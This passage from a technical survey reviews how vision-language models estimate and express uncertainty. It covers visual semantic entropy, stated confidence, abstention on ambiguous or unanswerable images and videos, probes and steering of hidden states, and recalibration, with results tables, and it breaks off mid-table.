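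*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a VLM can confidently repeat the same answer across samples. The model converts the image into numerical features, then writes an answer based on them. Sampling randomises the choice of words but not the features. If the features of an ambiguous object point strongly to "pouch", the model will write "pouch" nearly every time, even when the object is a bag.

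To test this, they took misleading images that Qwen2.5-VL had answered incorrectly about. They converted each image's features into probabilities over the model's vocabulary, then compared the images whose probabilities were most concentrated on a few words with those whose probabilities were most spread out. Semantic entropy was low for the first group and high for the second, although the model was wrong about all of them. Adding slight noise to the images raised the first group's entropy. The increase appeared in all four combinations of two models and two image sets, but was not statistically significant in one.

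Their method, visual semantic entropy, therefore makes ten noisy copies of the image and samples one answer for each. It groups the answers by meaning and picks a representative $p_k$ for each group. The uncertainty is the average distance in meaning between the representatives, weighted by the sizes of the groups:

$$\sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

In the earlier example, the model answered "pouch" six times, "bag" three times and "pocket" once. If the distances are 0.4 between pouch and bag, 0.6 between pouch and pocket, and 0.5 between bag and pocket, the score is 2 × (0.072 + 0.036 + 0.015) = 0.25. If "dog" and "ladder" replaced "bag" and "pocket", the distances and the score would be larger, but ordinary semantic entropy would still be 0.90.

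Huy and colleagues measured how well this score detected wrong answers, first on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that combine a photograph with general knowledge, and then on VILP, whose images contradict what the wording of the question suggests:

| Questions and model | Stated confidence | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
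| A-OKVQA, Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| VILP, Gemma 3 4B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The figures are AUROCs, and token entropy is the spread of the model's probabilities at each step of its answer, averaged over the steps. Visual semantic entropy has the highest AUROC in every row, but the gain for Gemma 3 on VILP is negligible. The token-based scores are far below those that Ferdous found for Qwen2-VL-2B. These questions are harder, and the models wrote free answers instead of choosing from four options, so uncertainty about wording also affected the scores.

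Most of the improvement comes from the noise. Adding it to ordinary semantic entropy raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA from 0.70 to 0.76, and the new formula added only another 0.02.

It is less clear that the noise works by revealing ambiguity in the relevant object. When Huy and colleagues added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answers, the AUROC was 0.79. When they added it only elsewhere in the picture, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the same formula without noise. Noise outside those objects therefore gave more than half the benefit of noise over the whole image. The rest of the picture may contain useful context, but noise may also expose answers that are fragile for other reasons.

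Some earlier methods reword the question as well as altering the image. Huy and colleagues found that the answers then depended more on the wording than on the version of the image, so the score partly measured sensitivity to phrasing. This is consistent with results from VLM-UQBench, where VL-Uncertainty, which changes both the question and the image, was worse than semantic entropy at identifying poor photographs. Its AUROC was 0.61 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.51 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 0.65 and 0.59 for semantic entropy.

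### Confidence stated in words

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a vision-language model is to add an instruction such as "give your confidence from 0 to 100%". This works with closed models, needs almost no extra computation and gives a number that anyone can understand. But the model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, and may write a percentage only because it often appears in such answers.

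Qwen2-VL-2B seems to have done this in Ferdous's experiment. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including the one in which it was practically guessing. SmolVLM usually did not state a usable confidence, and did so in only one of five trials with the best prompt. Ferdous notes that the prompt may have encouraged Qwen2-VL's constant answer, since the main experiment used only one template per model.

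Temperature scaling fitted to clean photographs made Qwen2-VL's calibration worse in strong low light. On clean photographs, the model was right 99% of the time but its stated confidence was about 0.90, so the best temperature was 0.5, which increases confidence. This reduced the ECE from 9.0% to 0.2%. In strong low light, the same correction raised a stated confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98 and increased the ECE from 65% to 76%.

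Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested larger models on a wider range of tasks. They asked each model to reason step by step and then give an answer and a percentage. These are results for exam questions from many subjects (MMMU-Pro) and for mathematics problems with diagrams (MathVision):

| Model | Exam questions: accuracy / ECE (%) | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE (%) |
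|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 / 4.7 | 56.0 / 11.1 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 / 17.4 | 52.4 / 32.7 |
| o1 | 70.4 / 24.5 | 51.0 / 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 / 32.1 | 43.0 / 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 / 39.2 | 40.8 / 58.0 |

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4.1, this sum is 97% on both the exam questions and the mathematics questions, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on mathematics, so its stated confidence hardly reflected the difficulty of the task. For o3, the sum is only an upper limit on average confidence. It is 78% on the exam questions and 67% on mathematics, so o3's confidence was probably lower on mathematics.

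Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to work with images as steps in their reasoning. This is plausible, but they were the only two such models in the study, and OpenAI keeps their training secret, so something else about that training could explain the result. Their advantage was also uneven. On another mathematics set, o3 had an ECE of 24% and o4-mini had 39%, compared with 49% for GPT-4.1.

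A model's calibration can also depend on whether it sees a problem as a picture or as text. Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problems in both forms, such as a graph of a function and its equation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 43% with pictures and 20% with text, and GPT-4.1 had 22% and 13%. Models solved fewer problems from pictures but did not lower their confidence to match. Only o3 was slightly better calibrated with pictures, with an ECE of 4% compared with 8% for text.

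To improve this, they asked the model to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description before solving the problem. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on pictures, the ECE fell from 43.1% to 36.5%. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which would account for about half of the improvement. Xiao, Xu and Gan make a similar distinction in *VL-Calibration*. A model can be wrong because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly from what it saw, and a single confidence percentage does not separate the two.

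*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), which covers three VLMs and three sets of questions, also reports that stated confidence was less reliable than token probabilities and agreement between answers, and was often too high.

### Does stated confidence fall as images get worse?

In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three models from 2023 and 2024. They added noise, blur or heavy compression to photographs at five levels of severity. The test had 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, and they checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

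On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, while confidence stayed about the same. On the hard questions, the gap between accuracy and confidence widened more clearly, and ECE rose with every kind of damage. In one example, GPT-4V correctly saw a tag on a sheep's ear and gave 95% confidence. After the researchers added moderate noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

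In the counting tasks, the models had to give a 95% confidence interval for the correct number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the intervals contained it. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but their intervals were far too narrow.

The researchers excluded refusals when calculating accuracy and confidence, which makes these results harder to interpret. GPT-4V refused more hard questions than any other model and had the lowest ECE, so some of its advantage may come from skipping pictures it would have got wrong. The models were more likely to recognise and refuse a badly blurred picture than a noisy one, which they sometimes took for a painting made of small dots.

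*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, disputes that ECE is the right standard here, arguing that "I'm 95% sure" is testimony and not a measurement. On this view, a model's stated confidence should be judged like a human witness's, by whether it responds to reasons for doubt and fits what the model could see. A model that remains 87% sure when an image is nearly dark does badly by this standard too.

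All of these experiments in which models stated their confidence as a percentage used models from 2025 or earlier. VLM-UQBench includes results for 2026 models, but these cover sampled answers and refusals, not stated percentages, so they do not show whether newer models state their confidence more accurately.

### Permission to abstain

The fourth reading is whether the model answers at all. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) tests how models respond when the prompt explicitly allows them to abstain. The details below come from the 2025 preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, which used six models released in 2024 and early 2025. In the first test, the models sorted 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with various amounts of noise, blur or other damage, into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy fell sharply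 as the noise increased, although the larger models sometimes declined to choose a class without being told they could.

They then added one sentence telling the models to answer "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous. The models answered "unknown" more often as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the rest of the images was much higher. The models must have had some information about which images they were likely to get wrong, but the original prompt had made them less likely to use it.

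The next test used unfamiliar images. In one part, 1,200 of 3,000 ordinary photographs showed something outside the ten classes. In the other, the models had to classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal. A third of the images were random lines. The last column follows from the precision and recall that Wang and Nalisnick report:

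| Model | Photographs outside the classes, rejected (%) | Random lines, rejected (%) | Real ECGs, rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72 | 31 | 7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 76 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78 | 100 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97 | 97 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99 | 100 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 100 | 89 |

With photographs, the best models caught nearly all the unfamiliar images and rejected at most about 2% of the valid ones. With ECGs, GPT-4o-mini and the largest Qwen model rejected most of the real recordings as well. These rejections may be partly justified, because the prompt also allowed "unknown" for a signal that the model could not classify, and a model that cannot read ECGs should probably decline. Qwen2 7B accepted almost every real ECG, but the scores do not measure whether it diagnosed them correctly.

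Letting VLMs answer "unknown" improved their accuracy very little on pictures of galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick used 5,000 pictures from Galaxy Zoo 2, for which volunteers had described the galaxies' shapes. A picture is probably ambiguous when volunteers disagree about it. The VLMs became less accurate as disagreement increased, but their confidence, estimated from repeated answers, did not fall. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models lacked the specialist knowledge to notice the ambiguity. For example, a model that does not know what spiral arms look like in a faint picture can't tell that they are hard to make out.

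Abstention rates also depend on whether the prompt asks for short answers. When Wang and colleagues told four of the VLM-UQBench models to give short answers, the models' refusal rates on the same poor photographs fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. A refusal rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate with another.

### Using captions to predict abstention

Abstention gives only a yes or no for each image. To get a graded score, Wang and Nalisnick had each model write 20 captions for the same image. They converted each caption into a list of numbers $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and calculated the diversity of the $n$ captions as

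$$1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 for two captions with the same representation and lower for captions with different meanings. Diversity is close to zero if a model describes a clear photograph as a cat on a sofa every time. It is higher if the model's captions for a noisy version vary between a cat, a pillow and a snowy field.

On the damaged photographs, caption diversity increased with the amount of noise, and rejected images had more diverse captions than accepted ones. On the galaxy pictures, caption diversity stayed flat as volunteers disagreed more. Someone using a VLM in a new field could therefore check caption diversity before relying on abstention, without correct labels. They would still need images with different known degrees of ambiguity, but they could make these by adding noise to clear ones.

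The score has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because it depends on variety in what the model writes. Low variety can mean that an image is clear or that the model doesn't recognise the difficulty. The galaxy captions show the second case, which only the volunteers' disagreement revealed.

### When the correct option is missing

Fazla and colleagues also tested whether models notice that a multiple-choice question has no correct option. They left the medical image unchanged and replaced the correct answer with "None of the options is correct". A model that recognised the original answer should choose the new option, and one that is unsure should at least become less confident.

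Accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 percentage points across the 12 models. The unfamiliar option alone did not cause this drop, since adding it as an extra choice while keeping the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 points.

Agreement among a model's ten sampled answers is one of the measures they tested. The table estimates average agreement by adding accuracy and ECE, which assumes that the models were overconfident throughout:

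| Model | Accuracy, original / answer removed (%) | Estimated agreement, original / answer removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 / 31 | 86 / 85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42 / 10 | 76 / 76 |
| Molmo-7B | 34 / 2 | 79 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47 / 31 | 75 / 62 |

Molmo-7B almost never chose the new option, yet its answers remained as consistent as before. For most models and measures, Fazla and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell sharply while uncertainty barely changed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is an exception in this table. Its agreement fell by about as much as its accuracy, and its semantic entropy changed almost as much, but the other six measures changed much less.

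Uncertainty on the original question was somewhat more useful. Fazla and colleagues checked whether a model's initial uncertainty predicted which of its correct answers would become wrong. When they only added the extra option, the best uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. When they removed the correct answer, the values were 0.65 and 0.63. Initial uncertainty therefore helps somewhat to identify the answers that are likely to become wrong, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular answer will.

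### Blended images

None of these tests sets a target probability for a VLM's confidence on an individual image. No published study seems to have tested generative VLMs on a series of blends between two classes and compared their confidence with the known mixing ratios. No single study appears to combine mixup for image classifiers with in-filling for VLMs either, so the evidence on the two methods comes from different models and measures.

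The closest test is PixMix, one of the kinds of image damage used by Wang and Nalisnick. It blends a photograph with pictures such as fractals, and they report that allowing models to abstain helped in much the same way as it did with noise. But a fractal is not one of the classes the model can choose from, so the blend makes a cat harder to recognise without making it look like a dog. There is therefore no ratio of cat to dog against which to judge a confidence of 0.7.

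A direct test should use images of a single animal with features of both classes. If a cat and a dog were overlaid instead, a VLM, like a person, could recognise a double exposure and be certain that both animals were present, so making it choose one would rule out the best answer. People's votes on each image could serve as a target for the VLM's probabilities for the two words, the shares of its sampled answers and its stated percentage. Comparing each with the votes would show which of the three is closest.

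## Whether models register missing evidence without saying so

Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall, and a VLM asked where it stopped answers "left" even though the wall hides the outcome. The model may have failed to detect that the outcome was hidden, or it may have registered this internally and answered anyway. These failures are hard to distinguish using word probabilities, sampled answers, stated confidence or abstention, because all of these come from the model's output. A model that doesn't detect the missing evidence needs better perception, while one that does may only need a prompt or training that makes abstaining acceptable.

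Researchers have found signals in models' internal activity that separate answerable from unanswerable questions, even when the model answers both. However, the signals vary with the reason a question is unanswerable, and it is hard to show that they reflect a judgement about evidence.

### Reading and changing internal activity

As a VLM processes an image and a question, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It learns one weight per number and computes

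$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The VLM itself does not change.

A probe that works on new examples proves that the hidden states contain information correlated with answerability, but that information need not be about evidence. If every unanswerable video contains a grey wall, a probe can succeed by detecting grey. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information when it writes its answer.

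Steering addresses the second problem. Researchers subtract the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones and rescale the result to a length of one. They then add this direction $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, while the model processes other questions:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

If adding the direction $v$ makes the model abstain more and subtracting it makes the model abstain less, then $v$ can influence abstention. But $v$ might represent hedging in general rather than missing evidence, and artificially adding or subtracting it may have effects that the model's own activity never has.

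### Physics videos with unknowable outcomes

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of video questions. Each pair has an answerable version and one in which a single change makes the answer unknowable. In 202 pairs, a wall blocks the view of the outcome. In 500, the video stops before a chaotic process, such as dice tumbling down steps, has settled. In the other 702, the video stays the same but the question changes. The new question either asks about a detail the video can't show (202) or makes no sense (500), such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

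The score rewards a model only if it answers the answerable version correctly and abstains selectively:

$$\text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention rate} - \text{false abstention rate})$$

Accuracy and false abstention are measured on the answerable versions, and correct abstention on the unanswerable ones. For example, if a model given ten pairs answers seven of the answerable versions correctly, abstains on one of them, and abstains on four of the unanswerable versions, it scores 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.21. A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that answers every answerable question correctly but never abstains. The score's full name is Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, but it does not measure calibration in the usual sense because it ignores the model's confidence in its answers.

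Pramono and colleagues tested 16 VLMs, first with a prompt that did not mention abstaining and then with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct abstention (%) | Score | Score with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 49 | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct (235B) | 70 | 38 | 0.246 | 0.441 |
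| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 30 | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47 | 43 | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 28 | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72 | 18 | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.224 |

The best score without the instruction was 0.292. The instruction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct abstentions from 30% to 83%, but its false abstentions only from 1.5% to 4.2%, so the model must have had information about which questions it could answer. Qwen3-VL-8B gained least from the instruction, which matters because most of the internal tests used this model.

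Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models. In the three models with reasoning traces, 17% to 24% of the traces contained doubts that the final answer left out. These are the clearest cases of a model registering missing evidence and answering anyway, but they are a minority. In all six models, 87% to 99% of the unjustified answers described something that the video did not show. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a hidden object hitting a wall after 3.2 seconds and rebounding. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is expression rather than perception, but models could also invent such events because they fail to see what is missing.

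### Impossible questions and missing pictures

The median model abstained about four times as often when the question was impossible as when the video lacked the evidence. The gap was widest in the chaotic scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 58% of the nonsensical questions but only 10% of the videos that stopped early.

This comparison of language with vision is unfair, because a model can reject a question about the weight of a colour without watching the video. Questions about unobservable details require the video, and on those the gap was much smaller, at 18% against 13% for the same model.

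These figures also predate a correction of the benchmark. Pramono and colleagues reviewed the original 226 pairs with blocked views, discarded 24, corrected 22 and ran the models again. Gemini 2.5 Flash then abstained on 44% of the blocked views and 41% of the questions about unobservable details, so its gap disappeared. Qwen3-VL Instruct still had a large gap, abstaining on 14% of the blocked views and 45% of the questions about unobservable details.

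### What the probes read

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of pair had an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer onwards. Pramono and colleagues attribute this to visible differences between the videos, and base their claims only on probes trained on one kind of pair and tested on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC across the 12 such combinations averaged 0.79 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.91.

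The most informative combinations change both the type of scene and the part of the input that makes the question unanswerable. For example, a probe trained on blocked views sees pairs with the same question and different videos. If the test uses nonsensical questions, the pairs have the same video and different questions. A probe that had learned to detect walls would fail, since the wall is in neither version, and so would one that had learned to recognise odd wording, since the wording was the same throughout its training. These are the AUROCs for all four such combinations:

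| Training pairs → test pairs | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked view → nonsensical question | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Nonsensical question → blocked view | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Unobservable detail → video stops early | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Video stops early → unobservable detail | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The first row is good evidence against a simple construction trace. The others are less consistent, and LLaVA's last result is close to guessing.

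The figures are also too favourable, because Pramono and colleagues report the best layer for each combination, chosen using the test labels. Since the two versions are so easy to separate within each kind of pair, even an irrelevant direction might separate them in one of Qwen's 37 layers. A fair baseline would run the same search with probes trained on an irrelevant distinction. The paper reports shuffled-label checks only for probes tested on the kind of pair they were trained on. The four combinations in the table don't reuse answerable items between training and testing, but four of the others seem to.

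Another possibility is that the probe merely predicts that the model is about to abstain. To rule this out, Pramono and colleagues kept only the unanswerable items that the model had answered. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the averages for the three types of transfer fell by at most 0.03. For Gemma, they fell by up to 0.11 but remained well above chance.

Decoding across domains therefore makes it unlikely that a specific trace, such as a wall, explains the best results, but a more general signal that something about the input is unusual still could. A useful control, which TRAPSBench lacks, would be videos in which a wall of the same size hides nothing relevant, like the masks that Muhamath placed away from the object. If the probe also classified those videos as unanswerable, it would be reacting to the wall rather than to the missing evidence.

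### What steering changes

For the steering test, Pramono and colleagues took directions from one kind of pair and applied them to another, with 50 pairs per combination. They added the direction for answerable questions and subtracted it for unanswerable ones. The table shows abstention rates before and after, averaged over eight combinations:

| Model and prompt | Answerable, direction added (%) | Unanswerable, direction subtracted (%) |
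|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 0 → 1 | 10 → 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, told it may abstain | 11 → 54 | 67 → 32 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, standard | 3 → 17 | 47 → 40 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, told it may abstain | 25 → 39 | 78 → 70 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, standard | 13 → 50 | 41 → 35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, told it may abstain | 16 → 50 | 52 → 34 |

With the standard prompt, even a strong artificial signal did not make Qwen abstain. When the prompt allowed abstention, the same signal raised Qwen's abstention rate to 54%. This fits the idea that the prompt controls whether an internal signal affects the answer. But LLaVA abstained on half of the answerable questions with either prompt, so the explanation doesn't apply to every model.

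Steering also showed that Qwen has no single direction for missing evidence. The direction from blocked views raised abstention on answerable chaotic scenes from 18% to 90%. The direction from videos that stopped early raised abstention to 70% on chaotic scenes, but only from 0% to 2% on the other scenes. The two directions were almost at right angles (cosine −0.05). Both were applied at the same strength, so the second direction's weak effect on the other scenes also shows that Qwen does not abstain in response to just any disturbance of its hidden state.

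### Unedited photographs

If a signal appears in ordinary photographs, synthetic construction can't explain it. He and Chen tested 11 VLMs on 300 of their questions about unedited photographs, which they had screened for shortcuts. They presented each question in two ways. In one, the model received only the image and the question. In the other, it had to judge, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

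| Model | Unanswerable, abstained unprompted (%) | Unanswerable, rejected when asked to judge (%) | Answerable, rejected when asked to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 97 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 89 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 99 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 97 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13 | 68 | 19 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the clearest gap between judging that evidence is missing and saying so without being asked. The second column is not enough by itself, because Claude Haiku 4.5 also rejected most of the answerable questions. Qwen3.6-27B had an advantage because He and Chen had used it to select the unanswerable questions. A person checked 100 of the test questions and confirmed 93 of the annotations.

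Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions before the model began to write, even when the prompt did not ask it to judge answerability. He and Chen found the direction that separated the two kinds of question in the 3B version's hidden states when it was prompted to judge them. During ordinary answering, the same direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 under the judging prompt. For the 7B version, the figures were 0.94 and 0.95.

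But the signal alone was not enough to change the answer. He and Chen trained the 3B model to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining, which raised the share of correct choices from 57% to 77%. They then added a penalty that pushed the model's internal signal during ordinary answering closer to the one from the judging prompt, which raised the share by less than one further percentage point. Training the model more directly on the choice raised it to 86%.

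The signal also transferred poorly to other data. The next table shows the AUROC of two classifiers for the 3B model, both trained with He and Chen's questions. One reads the scores that the unchanged model gives to possible first words of its answer, and the other comes from He and Chen's trained version:

| Test set | Unchanged model | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| He and Chen's photographs | 0.91 | 0.93 |
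| TUBench | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| UNK-VQA | 0.56 | 0.58 |

TUBench contains tables, code and geometry, which a 3B model may not understand. That is less likely to explain the result on UNK-VQA, which uses everyday photographs. Some UNK-VQA questions are unanswerable because someone altered the image or the wording, whereas most of He and Chen's questions are about things that are too small or out of view. The hidden states might still contain a separate signal for the altered questions, but the classifiers did not find it. Decoding across domains almost failed here, although it worked for some of the physics videos.

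### Different reasons to abstain

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for signals of abstention with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used LLaVA-1.6, an open 7B model, and 25,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with an "Unanswerable" option. The 20,000 unanswerable questions were made in four ways, with 5,000 each: swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise and removing the correct option.

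They then selected features that were more active when the model correctly abstained than when it correctly answered. The best one separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers had excluded every unanswerable question that the model answered, so this result shows only what accompanies abstention, not whether the model detects missing evidence without saying so.

To steer the model, they strengthened three abstention features and weakened three answering features while it read the question. They compared this with rejecting answers that had a high uncertainty score:

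| Test | No change | Steering | Best uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| Correct option missing | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| Options do not fit the question | 37.2 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Question does not fit the image | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |

The UNK-VQA figures are the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and accuracy on unanswerable ones, which is low if either accuracy is low. The other figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model answered the solvable version and abstained on the unsolvable one.

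Steering beat the uncertainty scores when the question did not fit the image but did much worse than they did when only the correct option was missing. A lack of examples can't fully explain the second result, because a quarter of the original unanswerable questions were of that kind, although the filter may have removed many of them. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that noticing a missing option is a different task, since the image and question still imply an answer and the model has to check it against the list. They conclude that abstention depends on several signals, each tied to a source of unanswerability. Their text experiments also suggest this. In Qwen3.5-2B, features found with unsolvable mathematics problems improved abstention on other mathematics problems, but not on questions that require facts from several passages.

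Steering with random features gave 35.6 on UNK-VQA, almost the same as no steering, so the choice of features mattered. But adding a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, which uses no information about the image or the question, gave up to 38.0, close to the 38.7 from steering with the selected features. Most of the gain on UNK-VQA could therefore come from a greater general tendency to abstain.

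### From an internal signal to a reported uncertainty

Researchers trained the probe with the correct labels, so its output is not the model's own account of its uncertainty. The judging prompt comes closer because the model itself reports. GPT-5.4-mini's results show that a VLM can report its uncertainty fairly well for everyday photographs when asked, even if it almost never does so unprompted. A low rate of spontaneous abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot assess what it sees.

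A yes-or-no judgement is much less informative than a calibrated confidence. None of the three studies tested whether questions with a stated or decoded probability of 0.7 were answerable about 70% of the time, and AUROC doesn't measure this.

It is also unclear whether models have an internal signal for images they can't interpret, such as the galaxy pictures on which Wang and Nalisnick found no sign of uncertainty in the models' output. Researchers could train a probe on everyday photographs with varying amounts of noise and test whether its score rises with the volunteers' disagreement about the galaxies. If it did, the models would be registering ambiguity that they don't report. If it didn't, that would suggest they fail to detect the ambiguity, although the probe might have missed a different signal.

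## Correcting models with synthetic images, and how far the results hold for real ones

Researchers have also used synthetic images to correct models, either by fitting a temperature on generated images or by training on images with missing evidence. Both have lowered calibration error, and some of the gains carried over to real photographs.

A lower calibration error does not always mean better judgement. A VLM that responds "I don't know" to everything is right about every unanswerable question. Lowering all of an overconfident model's confidences by the same amount improves its ECE, but does not make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It is therefore important to check whether a corrected model still answers the questions it can answer, and whether its AUROC improves.

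### Fitting a temperature to generated images

Temperature scaling needs labelled images, which may not exist for a new task. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) generated labelled images from the class names alone. GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each class, and Stable Diffusion turned the descriptions into images. Each image's label was the class name it came from.

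They tested this on CLIP and similar models, using four groups of ImageNet classes. Each group has broad classes, such as "bag", and narrow ones, such as "backpack". In the test, the models always chose between narrow classes. Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature either to five generated pictures per broad class, which is 65 to 150 pictures in total, or to one per narrow class. These are the average results on sketches with one picture per narrow class:

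| Group of classes | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity13 | 15 | 5 |
| Entity30 | 16 | 4 |
| Living17 | 22 | 12 |
| Nonliving26 | 13 | 5 |

Generated images of narrow classes often worked better than real photographs, while generated images of broad classes were less effective. This is probably because the best temperature depends on how far the correct name's score is above the others. A list of 13 broad classes has few names similar to "bag", but a list of narrow classes may include both "backpack" and "purse", so a temperature that suits the first list may not suit the second. This mismatch did little harm when Tu and colleagues used real photographs. They attribute the weaker results for broad classes to the mismatch combined with the difference between generated and real images.

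Temperature scaling needs so few images because it fits only one number. With real photographs, the error stopped falling after 40 to 50 images, even on tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes, where most classes had no image.

CLIP-type models may also be unusually easy to correct in this way. After temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs, they had an average ECE of about 5% on other kinds of image, compared with 15% for classifiers trained on ImageNet. These 2024 results don't cover generative VLMs such as LLaVA.

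Recalibration that keeps a model's confidences in the same order cannot improve its AUROC. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) shows this with generative VLMs from three families. One of its methods, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts each confidence into a probability of being right. This lowered calibration error but left the AUROC unchanged. Adding signals from a detector of hallucinations (claims the image does not support) improved both. A model needs extra information like this, or further training, to rank its answers better.

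### Fine-tuning on CertainlyUncertain

Chandu and colleagues trained VLMs on CertainlyUncertain in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference answers, including "I don't know". R-tuning does the same, but first changes the reference to "I don't know" wherever the original model was wrong. Preference optimisation shows the model two answers to a question and trains it to prefer the correct one. These are the results for Qwen-VL-Chat in the 2024 preprint:

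| Training | Accuracy (%) | Confidence-weighted accuracy (%) | ECE on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 13.5 | 0.79 |
| None, but low-confidence answers become "I don't know" | 66.9 | 18.5 | 0.62 |
| Supervised, ordinary image instructions | 62.6 | 14.4 | 0.68 |
| Supervised, CertainlyUncertain | 78.6 | 49.4 | 0.31 |
| R-tuning, CertainlyUncertain | 78.3 | 45.6 | 0.37 |
| Preference optimisation, CertainlyUncertain | 69.3 | 19.4 | 0.78 |

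The fall in ECE is weak evidence of better judgement because the ECE covers only unanswerable questions. A model that always refused with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero.

Accuracy is more informative, because about half of the test questions are answerable and a model that always refused would score only about 50%. To reach 78.6%, the model must have scored at least 57% on the answerable half, even if it recognised every unanswerable question. Supervised fine-tuning therefore did more than train the model to refuse every question, although the model may now refuse some questions it could answer before.

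In-filling does not deserve all the credit, because only half of the training questions come from the image pairs.

Chandu and colleagues also tested the models on seven other datasets. The fairest comparison is between training on ordinary image instructions alone and training on the same instructions plus CertainlyUncertain:

| Test | Qwen-VL-Chat, without / with | LLaVA-1.5-7B, without / with |
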